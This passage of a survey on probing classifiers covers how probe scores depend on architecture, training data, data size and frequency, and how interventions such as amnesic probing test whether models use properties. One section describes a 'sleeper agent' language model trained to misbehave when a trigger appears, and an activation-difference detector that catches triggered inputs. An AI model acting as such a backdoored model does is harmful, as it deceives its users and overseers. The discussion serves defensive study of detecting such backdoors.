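Training every architecture on every dataset would separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data. The table shows invented probing accuracies for two architectures and two text datasets.

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 90 | 93 |
| Architecture B | 91 | 94 |

Suppose the only published models are A trained on collection 1 and B trained on collection 2. B leads by four points, but three of those points come from the training text and one from the architecture. If B had scored 88 on collection 1, it would be the worse architecture on collection 1 and the better one on collection 2, so no single number would describe its advantage.

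Training large models several times is expensive, and Belinkov wrote in 2021 that such experiments were lacking. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah later ran one in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025). The developers of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, had reported better results than those of the older DeBERTaV3, but had not disclosed their training data. Antoun and colleagues trained ModernBERT on the same French text as an existing French model with the DeBERTaV3 design. ModernBERT scored lower on all six measures, including recognizing names (92.0 against 93.4) and answering questions (81.3 against 83.0). A second ModernBERT, trained on a larger and more carefully filtered French collection, scored within 0.6 points of the first on every measure.

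The researchers got these scores by training the models further on each task, not by probing them, and the original comparison was in English. ModernBERT was also trained to fill in hidden words, while the DeBERTaV3 model was trained to detect replaced ones, so the difference that remains after matching the text reflects both architecture and objective. The amount of training cannot explain ModernBERT's lower scores, because ModernBERT went through the shared text about three times and the DeBERTaV3 model only once.

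*Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) takes the opposite approach, keeping BERT's architecture fixed and varying the training text, using collections such as film reviews, news and medical abstracts. It uses probes and other measures to compare the resulting representations, averaging the results over five random seeds.

### How much text different properties need

The amount of training text affects some properties much more than others. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) probed twelve models built like RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Three were trained on 1 million words, three on 10 million, three on 100 million and three on 1 billion, all from Wikipedia and self-published books. The comparison also included the public RoBERTa model, trained on about 30 billion words, and three copies with random weights.

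Zhang and colleagues trained MLP probes for ten edge probing tasks and fitted a curve to the scores. They then estimated how much text a model needs to achieve 90 per cent of the possible improvement over no training. For the ten tasks together, the estimate was less than 20 million words. For parts of speech, phrases and grammatical relations it was about 10 million, while the scores for tasks about meaning were still rising slightly after 100 million.

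The exception was a task based on Winograd sentences, in which common sense rather than grammar determines whom a pronoun refers to. Scores on this task rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words of training data. The dataset is small and the results are noisy, but a separate test, which had the models fill in missing facts without a probe, also showed most of its improvement after 100 million words.

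A researcher who probed only for grammar would find a model trained on 100 million words almost as good as one trained on 30 billion. But the model trained on more words did much better when Zhang and colleagues trained both further on language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions. Most scores on these tasks improved fastest once the original training data exceeded 1 billion words. Nearly identical probing accuracy for grammar is therefore poor evidence that two representations are equally good for other purposes.

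Description length led to the same conclusion as accuracy about the amount of training text. But the part of the code that describes the probe was generally shortest for the random networks. A probe that learns almost nothing from a representation takes few bits to describe, so the length of that part alone can't measure extractability.

Another probe gives different results for grammar on the same twelve models. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021) used a structural probe. This probe learns a linear transformation of the word vectors so that the squared distance between two words should match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The score below is the percentage of links between words that the probe recovers, ignoring their direction. The averages were calculated from the individual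 scores.

| Words of training text | Range over three models (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 55.8–57.0 | 56.2 |
| 10 million | 60.1–62.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 million | 68.5–70.0 | 69.3 |
| 1 billion | 70.8–77.2 | 73.6 |

The average rose by another 12 points between 10 million and 1 billion words, although Zhang and colleagues had found that the learning of grammar nearly levelled off at 10 million. A likely reason is that their probes only had to classify the relation between two given words, while the structural probe has to recover the whole tree with a linear transformation. Estimates of how much text a model needs to learn grammar depend on the probe and the task.

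The three models trained on 1 billion words differed by up to 6.5 points, more than the 4.4-point difference between the averages for models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words. Their training settings differed, but the highest- and lowest-scoring models predicted words almost equally well.

Neither study fully isolates the effect of the amount of text. The 30-billion-word model was also trained on news and web pages. The 1-million-word models were smaller, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million and 512 activations per layer instead of 768, because a larger network would have overfitted. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues probed layer 7 of every model, which is near the middle of the twelve-layer models. The smallest models have only six layers, so layer 7 can at best be their last. Some of the gap between 1 million and 10 million words may therefore come from differences in width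 or depth.

### Training a model only on the past tense

A researcher can test how training data affects probing accuracy by removing the variation in one property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, do this with a control dataset, a version of the original dataset in which the probed property has the same value in every example. Knowing that value cannot help the model with its task. If probing accuracy reflects what the task required the model to learn, it should therefore fall when the model trains on the control dataset.

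The original task was natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The full MultiNLI collection has 392,702 training pairs.

To build the control dataset for tense, Ravichander and colleagues used an automatic parser to label every sentence past or present by the form of its main verb. They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. For comparison, they drew a random sample of the same size from the full collection, so that the number of pairs could not explain any difference in the results.

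They then trained the same sentence encoders on each set. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order. The others were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process the sentence in both directions. A BiLSTM produces one vector per word, and the researchers turned these into a sentence vector by taking the last one, the average, or the highest value in each dimension. All the encoders started from GloVe word vectors, which already reflect patterns in a large amount of other text.

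Finally, Ravichander and colleagues froze the encoders and trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to predict the tense of the main verb. The sentences came from Conneau and colleagues' tense task. To prevent memorization, no main verb in the test sentences was also a main verb in the probe's training sentences. A probe that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent.

The table shows the probe's accuracy on tense for each encoder, including a rerun in which the word vectors started from random values.

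| Encoder | GloVe vectors, mixed tenses (%) | GloVe vectors, past tense only (%) | Random vectors, mixed tenses (%) | Random vectors, past tense only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 82.36 | 82.20 | 61.33 | 61.37 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| BiLSTM, highest values | 81.14 | 81.04 | 61.05 | 61.53 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.43 | 78.44 | 63.88 | 62.88 |

With GloVe vectors, removing the present-tense main verbs lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, and by less than 0.2 for three of the four encoders. Two other control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, also made little difference. The largest change was a 2.6-point drop in subject number accuracy for the BiLSTM that used its last state.

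The encoders trained on the narrower data did learn inference. On held-out past-tense pairs, the bag-of-words model trained on past-tense pairs was right 60.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for the one trained on mixed tenses.

### What the word vectors contribute

The starting word vectors mattered much more than the variation in tense. Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on the full MultiNLI collection, once with GloVe vectors and once with random ones. With random vectors instead of GloVe, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.74 to 60.14 per cent for the bag-of-words model, and from 74.61 to 62.96 per cent for the BiLSTM that used its last state.

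These encoders therefore depend on two datasets, the inference pairs and the much larger collection of text used to train GloVe. A researcher who attributed the 83.74 per cent to inference training would be crediting the wrong dataset. The same problem arises whenever someone probes a model trained in several stages.

More inference training may also make these properties harder to extract. In the published results, all three BiLSTMs with GloVe vectors scored lower on all three properties after training on the full collection than after training on the smaller random samples, though the study does not discuss this comparison. The largest difference was for subject number in the BiLSTM that used its last state, where accuracy was 81.52 per cent with 102,452 pairs and 71.82 per cent with 392,702. A plausible explanation is that the encoders gradually lost information from GloVe that inference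 did not need. If so, the size of the original dataset had a larger effect than whether the property varied in it.

### Does the control dataset remove the property?

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that models can learn to encode properties that their training task does not require, but the tense experiment supports a weaker claim.

The control dataset was not purely past tense. The researchers' tense labels matched 89.37 per cent of those in the benchmark of Conneau and colleagues. If the remaining 10.63 per cent were all errors, and errors were equally common in the control dataset, about 15,000 of its 139,304 premises and hypotheses would have a main verb in the wrong tense. The true number could be lower, because the benchmark's labels also contain mistakes. Agreement was slightly lower for subject number (87.77 per cent) and object number (88.19 per cent).

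Correct labels would not have solved the whole problem, because the control dataset holds only the tense of the main verb constant. "She said that he is leaving" counts as past tense because its main verb is "said", but it also contains the present-tense verb "is". The encoder therefore still processes verbs in both tenses during training, and the difference between them may help it judge some pairs.

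The comparison also assumes that tense was useful in the mixed data. If few inference pairs depend on tense, removing its variation would have little effect on the encoder, whether or not training usually strengthens useful properties.

The study did not include an encoder with entirely random weights. With random word vectors, the probe scored 61 to 64 per cent after inference training, well above 50. It might have scored the same on an untrained encoder that preserved clues to tense, such as the word "yesterday" or other verbs in the sentence. The experiment therefore does not show whether inference training added information about tense, removed some or left it unchanged.

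An accuracy of 82 per cent on tense does not support the conclusion that inference requires the model to represent the tense of the main verb, because an encoder that had almost no use for that property scored nearly the same. Before this study, a researcher might have drawn that conclusion, as is common. The objection holds whether the encoder learned about tense or merely preserved it.

### A letter inserted at random

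A synthetic task avoids the uncertainty about labels. Ravichander and colleagues replaced the sentences with strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long. A hypothesis follows from a premise if both begin with the same letter. For example, "ba" follows from "b", but "ab" does not. They then inserted the letter c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The presence of c was unrelated to the correct answer, so a model could solve the task perfectly without retaining any information about it.

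A BiLSTM with 200 hidden units reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task. A probe trained on its vectors predicted whether a string contained c with 90.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.2 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

In three other versions of the data, c followed a pattern. In one, it appeared in every premise that began with the letter a, which did not by itself help predict the answer, and the probe scored 93.6 per cent. In another, it appeared in every premise and hypothesis that began with a, so it could replace part of the original rule. The probe scored 91.1 per cent, only 0.8 points more than with random noise. When c appeared exactly in the pairs where the hypothesis followed from the premise, the probe scored 100 per cent. Probing accuracy hardly distinguished a useful letter from a useless one except in this last, extreme case.

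The size of the representation also mattered. The BiLSTM's accuracy on the task stayed about the same from 10 to 600 hidden units, but c was harder to decode from the smaller versions. A small network has less room for information that its task does not need. Changing the probe's hidden layers from 10 to 1,000 units had no consistent effect, so a lack of capacity in the probe doesn't explain the result.

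Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove the random c by adversarial training. They trained a classifier to detect the letter while adjusting the BiLSTM to make that classifier fail. In all six settings the classifier's accuracy ended up below 50 per cent. Yet a new probe, trained after the BiLSTM was frozen, scored between 94.5 and 100 per cent, higher than the 90.3 per cent without adversarial training. The BiLSTM apparently still encoded the letter, but in a form the first classifier could not detect.

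The synthetic experiment also has no untrained network to compare against, so the BiLSTM may have preserved c without learning to encode it. But it is stronger evidence than the tense experiment that a property can be decodable without being relevant to the training task, because the labels are exact and the data was built so that the letter is useless for that task.

### Comparing irrelevant properties before and after training

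In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of shapes with different textures and colours, and trained image networks to recognize either shape, texture or colour. The other two properties varied independently of the correct answer. They then used linear probes to try to decode all three properties from the trained networks and from untrained ones.

Even on untrained networks, probes scored well above chance. In a second set of images, of large letters made of small ones, a probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify the large or the small letter with more than 60 per cent accuracy, where chance was 4.3 per cent. Training a network to recognize a property made that property easier to decode, unless probe accuracy was already at the maximum. Properties irrelevant to the task became harder to decode than before training,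 but probe accuracy for them remained above chance.

This result helps to interpret the experiments with tense and the letter c. Probes may predict an irrelevant property better than chance because training has only partly suppressed it. However, the parallel is imperfect because the irrelevant properties in the images varied between examples, while the tense of the main verb was meant to be constant.

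Training can also make useful properties harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen generated training images in which shape and colour both predicted the answer perfectly. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet. Shape was less decodable than colour, and in two of the layers it was less decodable than before training. The networks favoured the property that had been easier to decode from the start. A low score for shape would therefore show only that colour was an easier alternative in these images, since shape predicted the answer equally well. The same architecture trained on the same task could have produced a high score for shape if colour and shape had not been correlated in the images.

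### How often a fact appears in the training text

How often particular words appear in a large language model's training text may affect what a linear probe can extract. The evidence comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Each fact has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (playing an instrument) and an object (the trumpet).

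The researchers tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's computation for a whole relation. Let s be the activation vector for the subject at a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear steps lie between the two, but for some relations

o ≈ Ws + b

is a good approximation for nearly every subject. W comes from the model's derivatives, which measure how much each activation in o changes when an activation in s changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged these derivatives over eight examples of the relation, and multiplied the result by a constant chosen for that relation. The vector b is the average of what remains of o after subtracting the contribution of s.

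Each map was used to edit the vector for one subject so that the model would give another subject's object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The map's causality score is the share of these edits that succeeded, and a score above 0.9 counted as nearly perfect.

They then counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. For the OLMo models, whose developers have published the training data, this meant searching about 2 trillion tokens. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone, and 0.59 with the frequency of the objects alone.

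| Model | Co-occurrences above which maps were nearly perfect on average |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

For OLMo, the researchers also tested versions saved at eight points during training. Relations that had passed the threshold early already had good maps, so the number of co-occurrences seemed to matter more than the stage of training. The threshold was lower for larger models, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. GPT-J was also trained on different text, and the researchers counted its co-occurrences in whole documents instead of the shorter sequences used for OLMo. Its threshold is therefore another case where the effects of architecture and data can't be separated.

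A model can also answer correctly about a relation without having a good linear map for it. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84 per cent of the time, but the map for that relation had a causality score of only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations occurred together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

These maps come from the model's derivatives, not from training on labelled examples, so they are not probes, and the results do not show directly that probing accuracy rises with frequency. It is reasonable to infer that linear probes will do better on relations whose facts are common in the training text, because the model arranges those facts more regularly, but a probe might also find a linear rule that the derivatives miss. The researchers also did not retrain a model after changing how often a fact appears. Common relations,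 such as those between countries and their largest cities, may be easier to represent for reasons other than frequency.

If probing accuracy rises with how often the training text mentions a fact, a probing dataset of famous people and large countries will give higher scores than one of obscure people and small towns. One model may then outscore another because its training text mentioned the tested facts more often. Where the training text is public, researchers can check this by counting how often each fact appears and comparing models on facts with similar counts.

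Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate word frequencies from the quality of the linear maps for models whose training text is undisclosed. In 65 per cent of cases, a predictor fitted to OLMo estimated how often an object occurred in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten. Always predicting the average did so in 31 per cent of cases. The predictor worked much less well for co-occurrences, where guessing the average was fairly accurate. These estimates could not be used to correct a comparison of linear maps for frequency, because they are calculated from the quality of those same maps.

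## What may be claimed from a probing result

Suppose a paper claims that a language model represents parts of speech well because a probe labels 95 per cent of words correctly. This claim is absolute because it doesn't compare the model with anything. A relative claim would be that a linear probe labels more words correctly from this model's activations than from another model's, given the same labelled examples.

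### The argument against absolute claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. A probing score depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and the original dataset.
2. No setting of these is the correct one for measuring how well a representation encodes a property.
3. Switching between reasonable settings moves the score about as much as the differences that researchers interpret.
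4. Therefore the score alone does not show how well a representation encodes a property.

Because of how researchers compute it, a probing score depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the network's training text and the random seed. Which of these are free choices depends on the claim. If the claim is about one trained network, only the probe and the probing dataset are free choices, because the network's weights and training text are part of what the researcher wants to measure. For a claim about a design, such as "recurrent networks represent tense well", the training text and the random seed are free choices too.

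The claim that no setting is correct is easier to dispute. Pimentel and colleagues' objections rule out both the simplest probe and the most accurate one. A probe that decodes the property in the same way as the network's later layers would be a better candidate, but nobody knows in advance how those layers decode it, or whether they do. News articles and forum posts both contain nouns and verbs, and neither is a more correct choice of probing dataset for testing for them.

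Probing results can vary widely with the amount of training data and the choice of dataset. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, a trained network's lead over an untrained one depended heavily on how many labelled sentences the probe was trained on. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate questions that the language model Gemma 3 4B answered correctly ten times out of ten from questions that it always got wrong. The AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on general questions from the web. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have called the signal excellent or weak, depending on which one it was.

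If a probe predicts a property with 99 per cent accuracy on new, well-controlled examples, it can decode that property from the model's activations on those examples, but its accuracy is not a reliable measure of the representation's quality.

### Giving the scale fixed points

One reply is that baselines and skylines make the score meaningful. Belinkov lists skylines that researchers have used: an estimate of human performance, the best published result, and a dedicated model that learns to predict the property from the raw input. A researcher can report how much of the range between baseline and skyline the probe covers, as Garg did to correct for less informative data.

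However, the share depends on which fixed points the researcher picks. The table shows the calculation for the score of 87.9 on Conneau and colleagues' tense task.

| Baseline (%) | Skyline (%) | Share of the range covered |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer, 50.0 | Perfect score, 100 | 76% |
| Same network with random weights, 78.2 | Perfect score, 100 | 44% |
| Average of the word vectors, 89.1 | Perfect score, 100 | −11% |
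| Constant answer, 50.0 | Labels that a human check found correct, 85.0 | 108% |

A dedicated model's score is not a true upper bound either, because a probe on a language model may score higher. The dedicated model learns only from the labelled examples, whereas the probe also benefits from the language model's training text. Each row still supports a relative claim, such as that the probe does better on the trained network than on the random one, but the rows cannot be combined into a single assessment of the network.

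### Rankings that hold across probes

Another reply is that rankings often stay the same even when scores change. According to Belinkov, a few studies found that more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends. His examples are the sentence-vector study by Conneau and colleagues and his own 2018 thesis on machine translation and speech recognition. He calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal.

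In a recent example that varied the dataset instead of the probe, Cavus and colleagues compared Gemma 3 4B with a related model, MedGemma 4B. Gemma led by 0.974 to 0.955 on biomedical questions, 0.811 to 0.735 on trivia and 0.628 to 0.612 on web questions. The ranking stayed the same although Gemma's own score varied by 0.35 across the datasets.

With only three datasets, though, one of two equally good models would lead on all three a quarter of the time if the results were independent. The labels also came from each model's own answers, so the two probes had different tasks. And a constant bias can make a ranking stable. For example, a wider network may lead with every linear probe and on every dataset because it is wider.

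Rankings can also reverse, as they did for ELMo's two layers when they were ranked by selectivity instead of accuracy. The table below uses invented numbers to show a reversal with two models, two probes and two datasets. In this example, every probe had the same number of labelled examples, and the test sets are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the differences.

| Probe and dataset | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Leader |
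|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, news articles | 92 | 88 | A by 4 |
| Linear, forum posts | 85 | 82 | A by 3 |
| MLP, news articles | 95 | 94 | A by 1 |
| MLP, forum posts | 90 | 93 | B by 3 |

Model A's score varies by 10 points across the four rows, while the two models never differ by more than 4 points in any row. The results do not support the claim that Model A represents parts of speech better, because Model B scores higher with the MLP on forum posts. Averaging all four rows would put A ahead by 1.25 points, but there is no particular reason to prefer that average. Averaging only the MLP rows would put B ahead by 1 point.

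The researcher can still make a narrower claim, that with this many labelled examples, a linear probe decodes parts of speech more accurately from A than from B on both news and forum text. The reversal also suggests that B may encode some distinctions common in forum posts in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. If A had led in all four rows, the researcher could have dropped the restriction to linear probes, but the claim would still have applied only to the probes and texts tested.

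### When a practical purpose fixes the probe

The strongest objection to the idea that no test setting should be preferred over others comes from engineering. Someone who plans to run a particular detector on a particular kind of text has a reason to test that detector on that kind of text.

Barez and colleagues describe such a case from work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2024. The network was a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input and then to misbehave. The researchers took pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes or with no. They subtracted the average activation vector for one answer from the average for the other:

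u = average of h over "yes" prompts − average of h over "no" prompts.

The detector's score for a new input is the dot product h · u. The detector identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. For detecting triggered inputs, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction u.

An absolute claim about the detector's performance is justified here, but only for this model and these inputs. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that triggered and normal inputs were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the direction u represents danger or deception in particular.

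The purpose also determines which measure matters, and that measure may not be AUROC or accuracy. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. Most research on what networks represent has no such purpose by which to decide these questions.

### Decodable, extractable and used

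The remaining reply is that researchers can bypass the score by changing the network's activations and observing the effect on its output. This answers a different question, so it helps to separate three claims.

A property is decodable if some specified probe predicts it from the activations better than a suitable baseline does. It is more extractable the less effort it takes to decode, which description length and similar measures are meant to measure. A property is used if the network's output depends on it.

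A property can be easy to decode from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is 3h₁ + 0h₂. If h₂ is 1 for past-tense verbs and 0 for other verbs, and h₁ is unrelated to tense, a linear probe can decode tense perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output.

Lee and colleagues also separate formation from use in their definition of a linear representation. Formation means that, for a given model, layer, property and set of inputs, some linear map predicts the property with an expected loss of at most ε. Use means that a specified change to the representation produces the corresponding change in the output. Probing alone can support only a claim about formation, and the researcher has to choose ε.

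### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property and measuring the damage. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's activations. Then they deleted the part of each activation vector that the classifier relied on. For a classifier with a single direction w, the new vector is

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

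For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h̃ is (0, 4). A new classifier can often still predict the property from other directions, so they repeated the procedure until the classifier's accuracy was within one point of what it would get by always giving the most common label. They then passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

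Deleting any directions from BERT's representations could hurt its predictions, so "Amnesic Probing" also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94 per cent of the time before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
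|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probing accuracy for a property does not entail that the model uses it. Their probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85 and 83 per cent accuracy, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy at predicting words. Removing coarse parts of speech reduced it by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, they report no correlation between probing accuracy and importance to the model's predictions.

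The evidence for the lack of correlation is weak. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure, because always giving the same answer scores 86 per cent on names and 11 per cent on grammatical relations. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beat that baseline gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage, which is also not significant but is far from zero.

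The damage also increased with the number of dimensions deleted for each property, without exception. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. They also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so deleting the dimensions for grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

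The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since a single property that is decodable but unused is enough to show that decodability does not imply use. But when BERT had to guess a hidden word, the task it was trained for, removing phrase ends lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3. Phrase boundaries may therefore help a little in guessing hidden words, although they contribute nothing when BERT can see the word.

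### Correcting a network through its probe

An earlier intervention led to a more favourable view of probes. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied a recurrent language model with two layers of 650 units. In a sentence such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model has to remember that "estimate" is singular in order to prefer "suggests" to "suggest". Linear probes predicted from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. Probes on the second layer's hidden activations were 90 per cent accurate on sentences where the model preferred the right verb and 62 per cent on those where it preferred the wrong one.

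Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to correct the model. They paused it after the subject, predicted the verb's number with the probes, and calculated how to change each activation to bring the prediction closer to the right answer. They moved the activations a small step in that direction and resumed the model. Its accuracy in selecting the right verb rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the test sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on grammatical but meaningless sentences. They concluded that probes can pick up features that the network actually uses.

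The experiment shows that the probes' directions can influence the verb. It is less clear how much the model relied on those directions before the correction, because the correction supplied the right answer from outside the model. The study also reports no comparison with equally large changes in other directions.

The two studies reach compatible conclusions, although Belinkov contrasts them. Giulianelli and colleagues show that a probe can find features that affect a network's output, and Elazar and colleagues show that it can also find features that do not. The studies examined different networks and properties, and neither allows a researcher to infer from a probe's 90 per cent accuracy on a new property whether the network uses that property.

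### What interventions leave open

Barez and colleagues list reasons for caution about removal experiments. Erasing a property may leave some of it behind or damage other properties. Even if the output doesn't change, the network may still use the property, because it may have a second copy or another route to the same answer. For example, if a researcher erases a noun's part of speech at an early layer, later layers may recover it from the neighbouring words.

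Activation patching replaces part of the model's activations instead of deleting it. A researcher runs the model on an input that has the property, records the part of the activations that lies along the probe's directions, and inserts it while the model processes an input without the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the model can use what the probe found. But the researcher has to choose the layer, component and word position, and each choice may affect the result.

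Flexible methods cause the same problem for interventions as for probes. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues, who found that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialized network to any causal model the researcher chooses.

An effect on the output also does not show where the network stores the property. In experiments by Cavus and colleagues, a sparse probe selected nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons as signs of hallucination on trivia questions. Switching them off lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant change. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2 per cent. The significance test compared switching off the selected neurons with no intervention, not with switching off random ones, so the evidence that these nine are special is weaker than the p-value suggests.

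The selection was also unstable. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with other neurons. With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons instead of picking a few, at most a quarter of the neurons selected were also on the original list. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the original neurons carry a predictive signal with some causal effect, but that many others could have taken their place.

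Interventions are the right way to test whether a model uses a property. They do not support claims about how well the property is encoded, because damage to the output does not measure encoding. They also need their own controls.

### What a failed probe shows

Chance-level accuracy shows that this kind of probe, trained this way on these examples, did not predict the property from this layer. The network may still encode the property in a form too complex for the probe. There may also be too few training examples, or the labels may not match the distinctions the network makes, as with the black and white Othello pieces.

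A model can use information that a linear probe predicts no better than chance, because later nonlinear layers can apply rules that the probe cannot express, such as "exactly one of these two activations is high". Elazar and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a model cannot use information on which a probe is at chance. That would hold if the probe could express everything that the later layers can. The inference is safer for the last layer, where only a linear step separates the activations from the output scores.

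A probe's failure is more informative when the researcher states what it rules out. Suppose a linear probe labels 500 of 1,000 test items correctly on a balanced yes-or-no task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent, so this trained probe is very probably less than 54 per cent accurate on such items. The researcher can then train the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, on a representation known to encode the property linearly. If that probe succeeds, neither the labels nor the size of the dataset is likely to explain the original failure.

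### Whether decoding amounts to representing

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the decoder's dictum, the inference that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, then there is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The usual defence is that the brain has to decode its own signals and a linear classifier does something similar to what a single neuron could do with its inputs, so the brain could read whatever the classifier can.

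Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy, meaning that they use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain computes anything like it. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex (V1) and 65 per cent from area V5/MT+. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Ranking the two areas by accuracy would therefore have wrongly identified V1 as the one more specialised for motion. A bias in how V1 responds seems to explain its higher score.

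A classifier's failure can also mislead, because the information it did not detect may still be present. Classifiers could not identify individual faces from scans of certain areas of the macaque brain, even though recordings from single neurons showed that these areas strongly represent facial identity.

Part of this criticism does not apply to artificial networks, because a brain scan averages over many neurons, while a probe receives the same numbers as the next layer. But linear classifiers trained on a network's activations still use any information that helps them separate the classes. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates a related error with a simulation in which the researchers decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding succeeded because one form maps systematically onto the other, even though the two represent numbers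 differently.

Ritchie and colleagues discuss comparing decoding with behaviour as an improvement. In one experiment, classifiers could decode a shape's category from two regions of the visual cortex, but in only one region were they more accurate when the person had answered correctly. Giulianelli and colleagues make the same kind of comparison between sentences that the model got right and sentences it got wrong. Ritchie and colleagues still consider this link between decoding and behaviour insufficient, because a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use.

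Philosophers differ on what a state must do, beyond carrying information, to count as a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and argues that even high mutual information does not show that a system has a state that functions as a representation. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

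Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three criteria for representation in language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. The last criterion is meant to help explain errors. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation vector can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

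Harding's test for whether activations carry information about a property is whether a probe can predict it on new data with a loss below a threshold. To test whether the system uses that information, Harding intervenes on the activations to make every plausible probe's predictions of the property less certain, while leaving the other information intact. If the system then performs worse, it was using the information. A probe is plausible if it could resemble how the later layers decode the property. Harding suggests that it should be linear and no larger than necessary, but treats exactly which probes qualify as an open problem. The same gap undermines absolute claims, because the argument against them depends on there being no privileged setting, and a known set of plausible probes would provide one.

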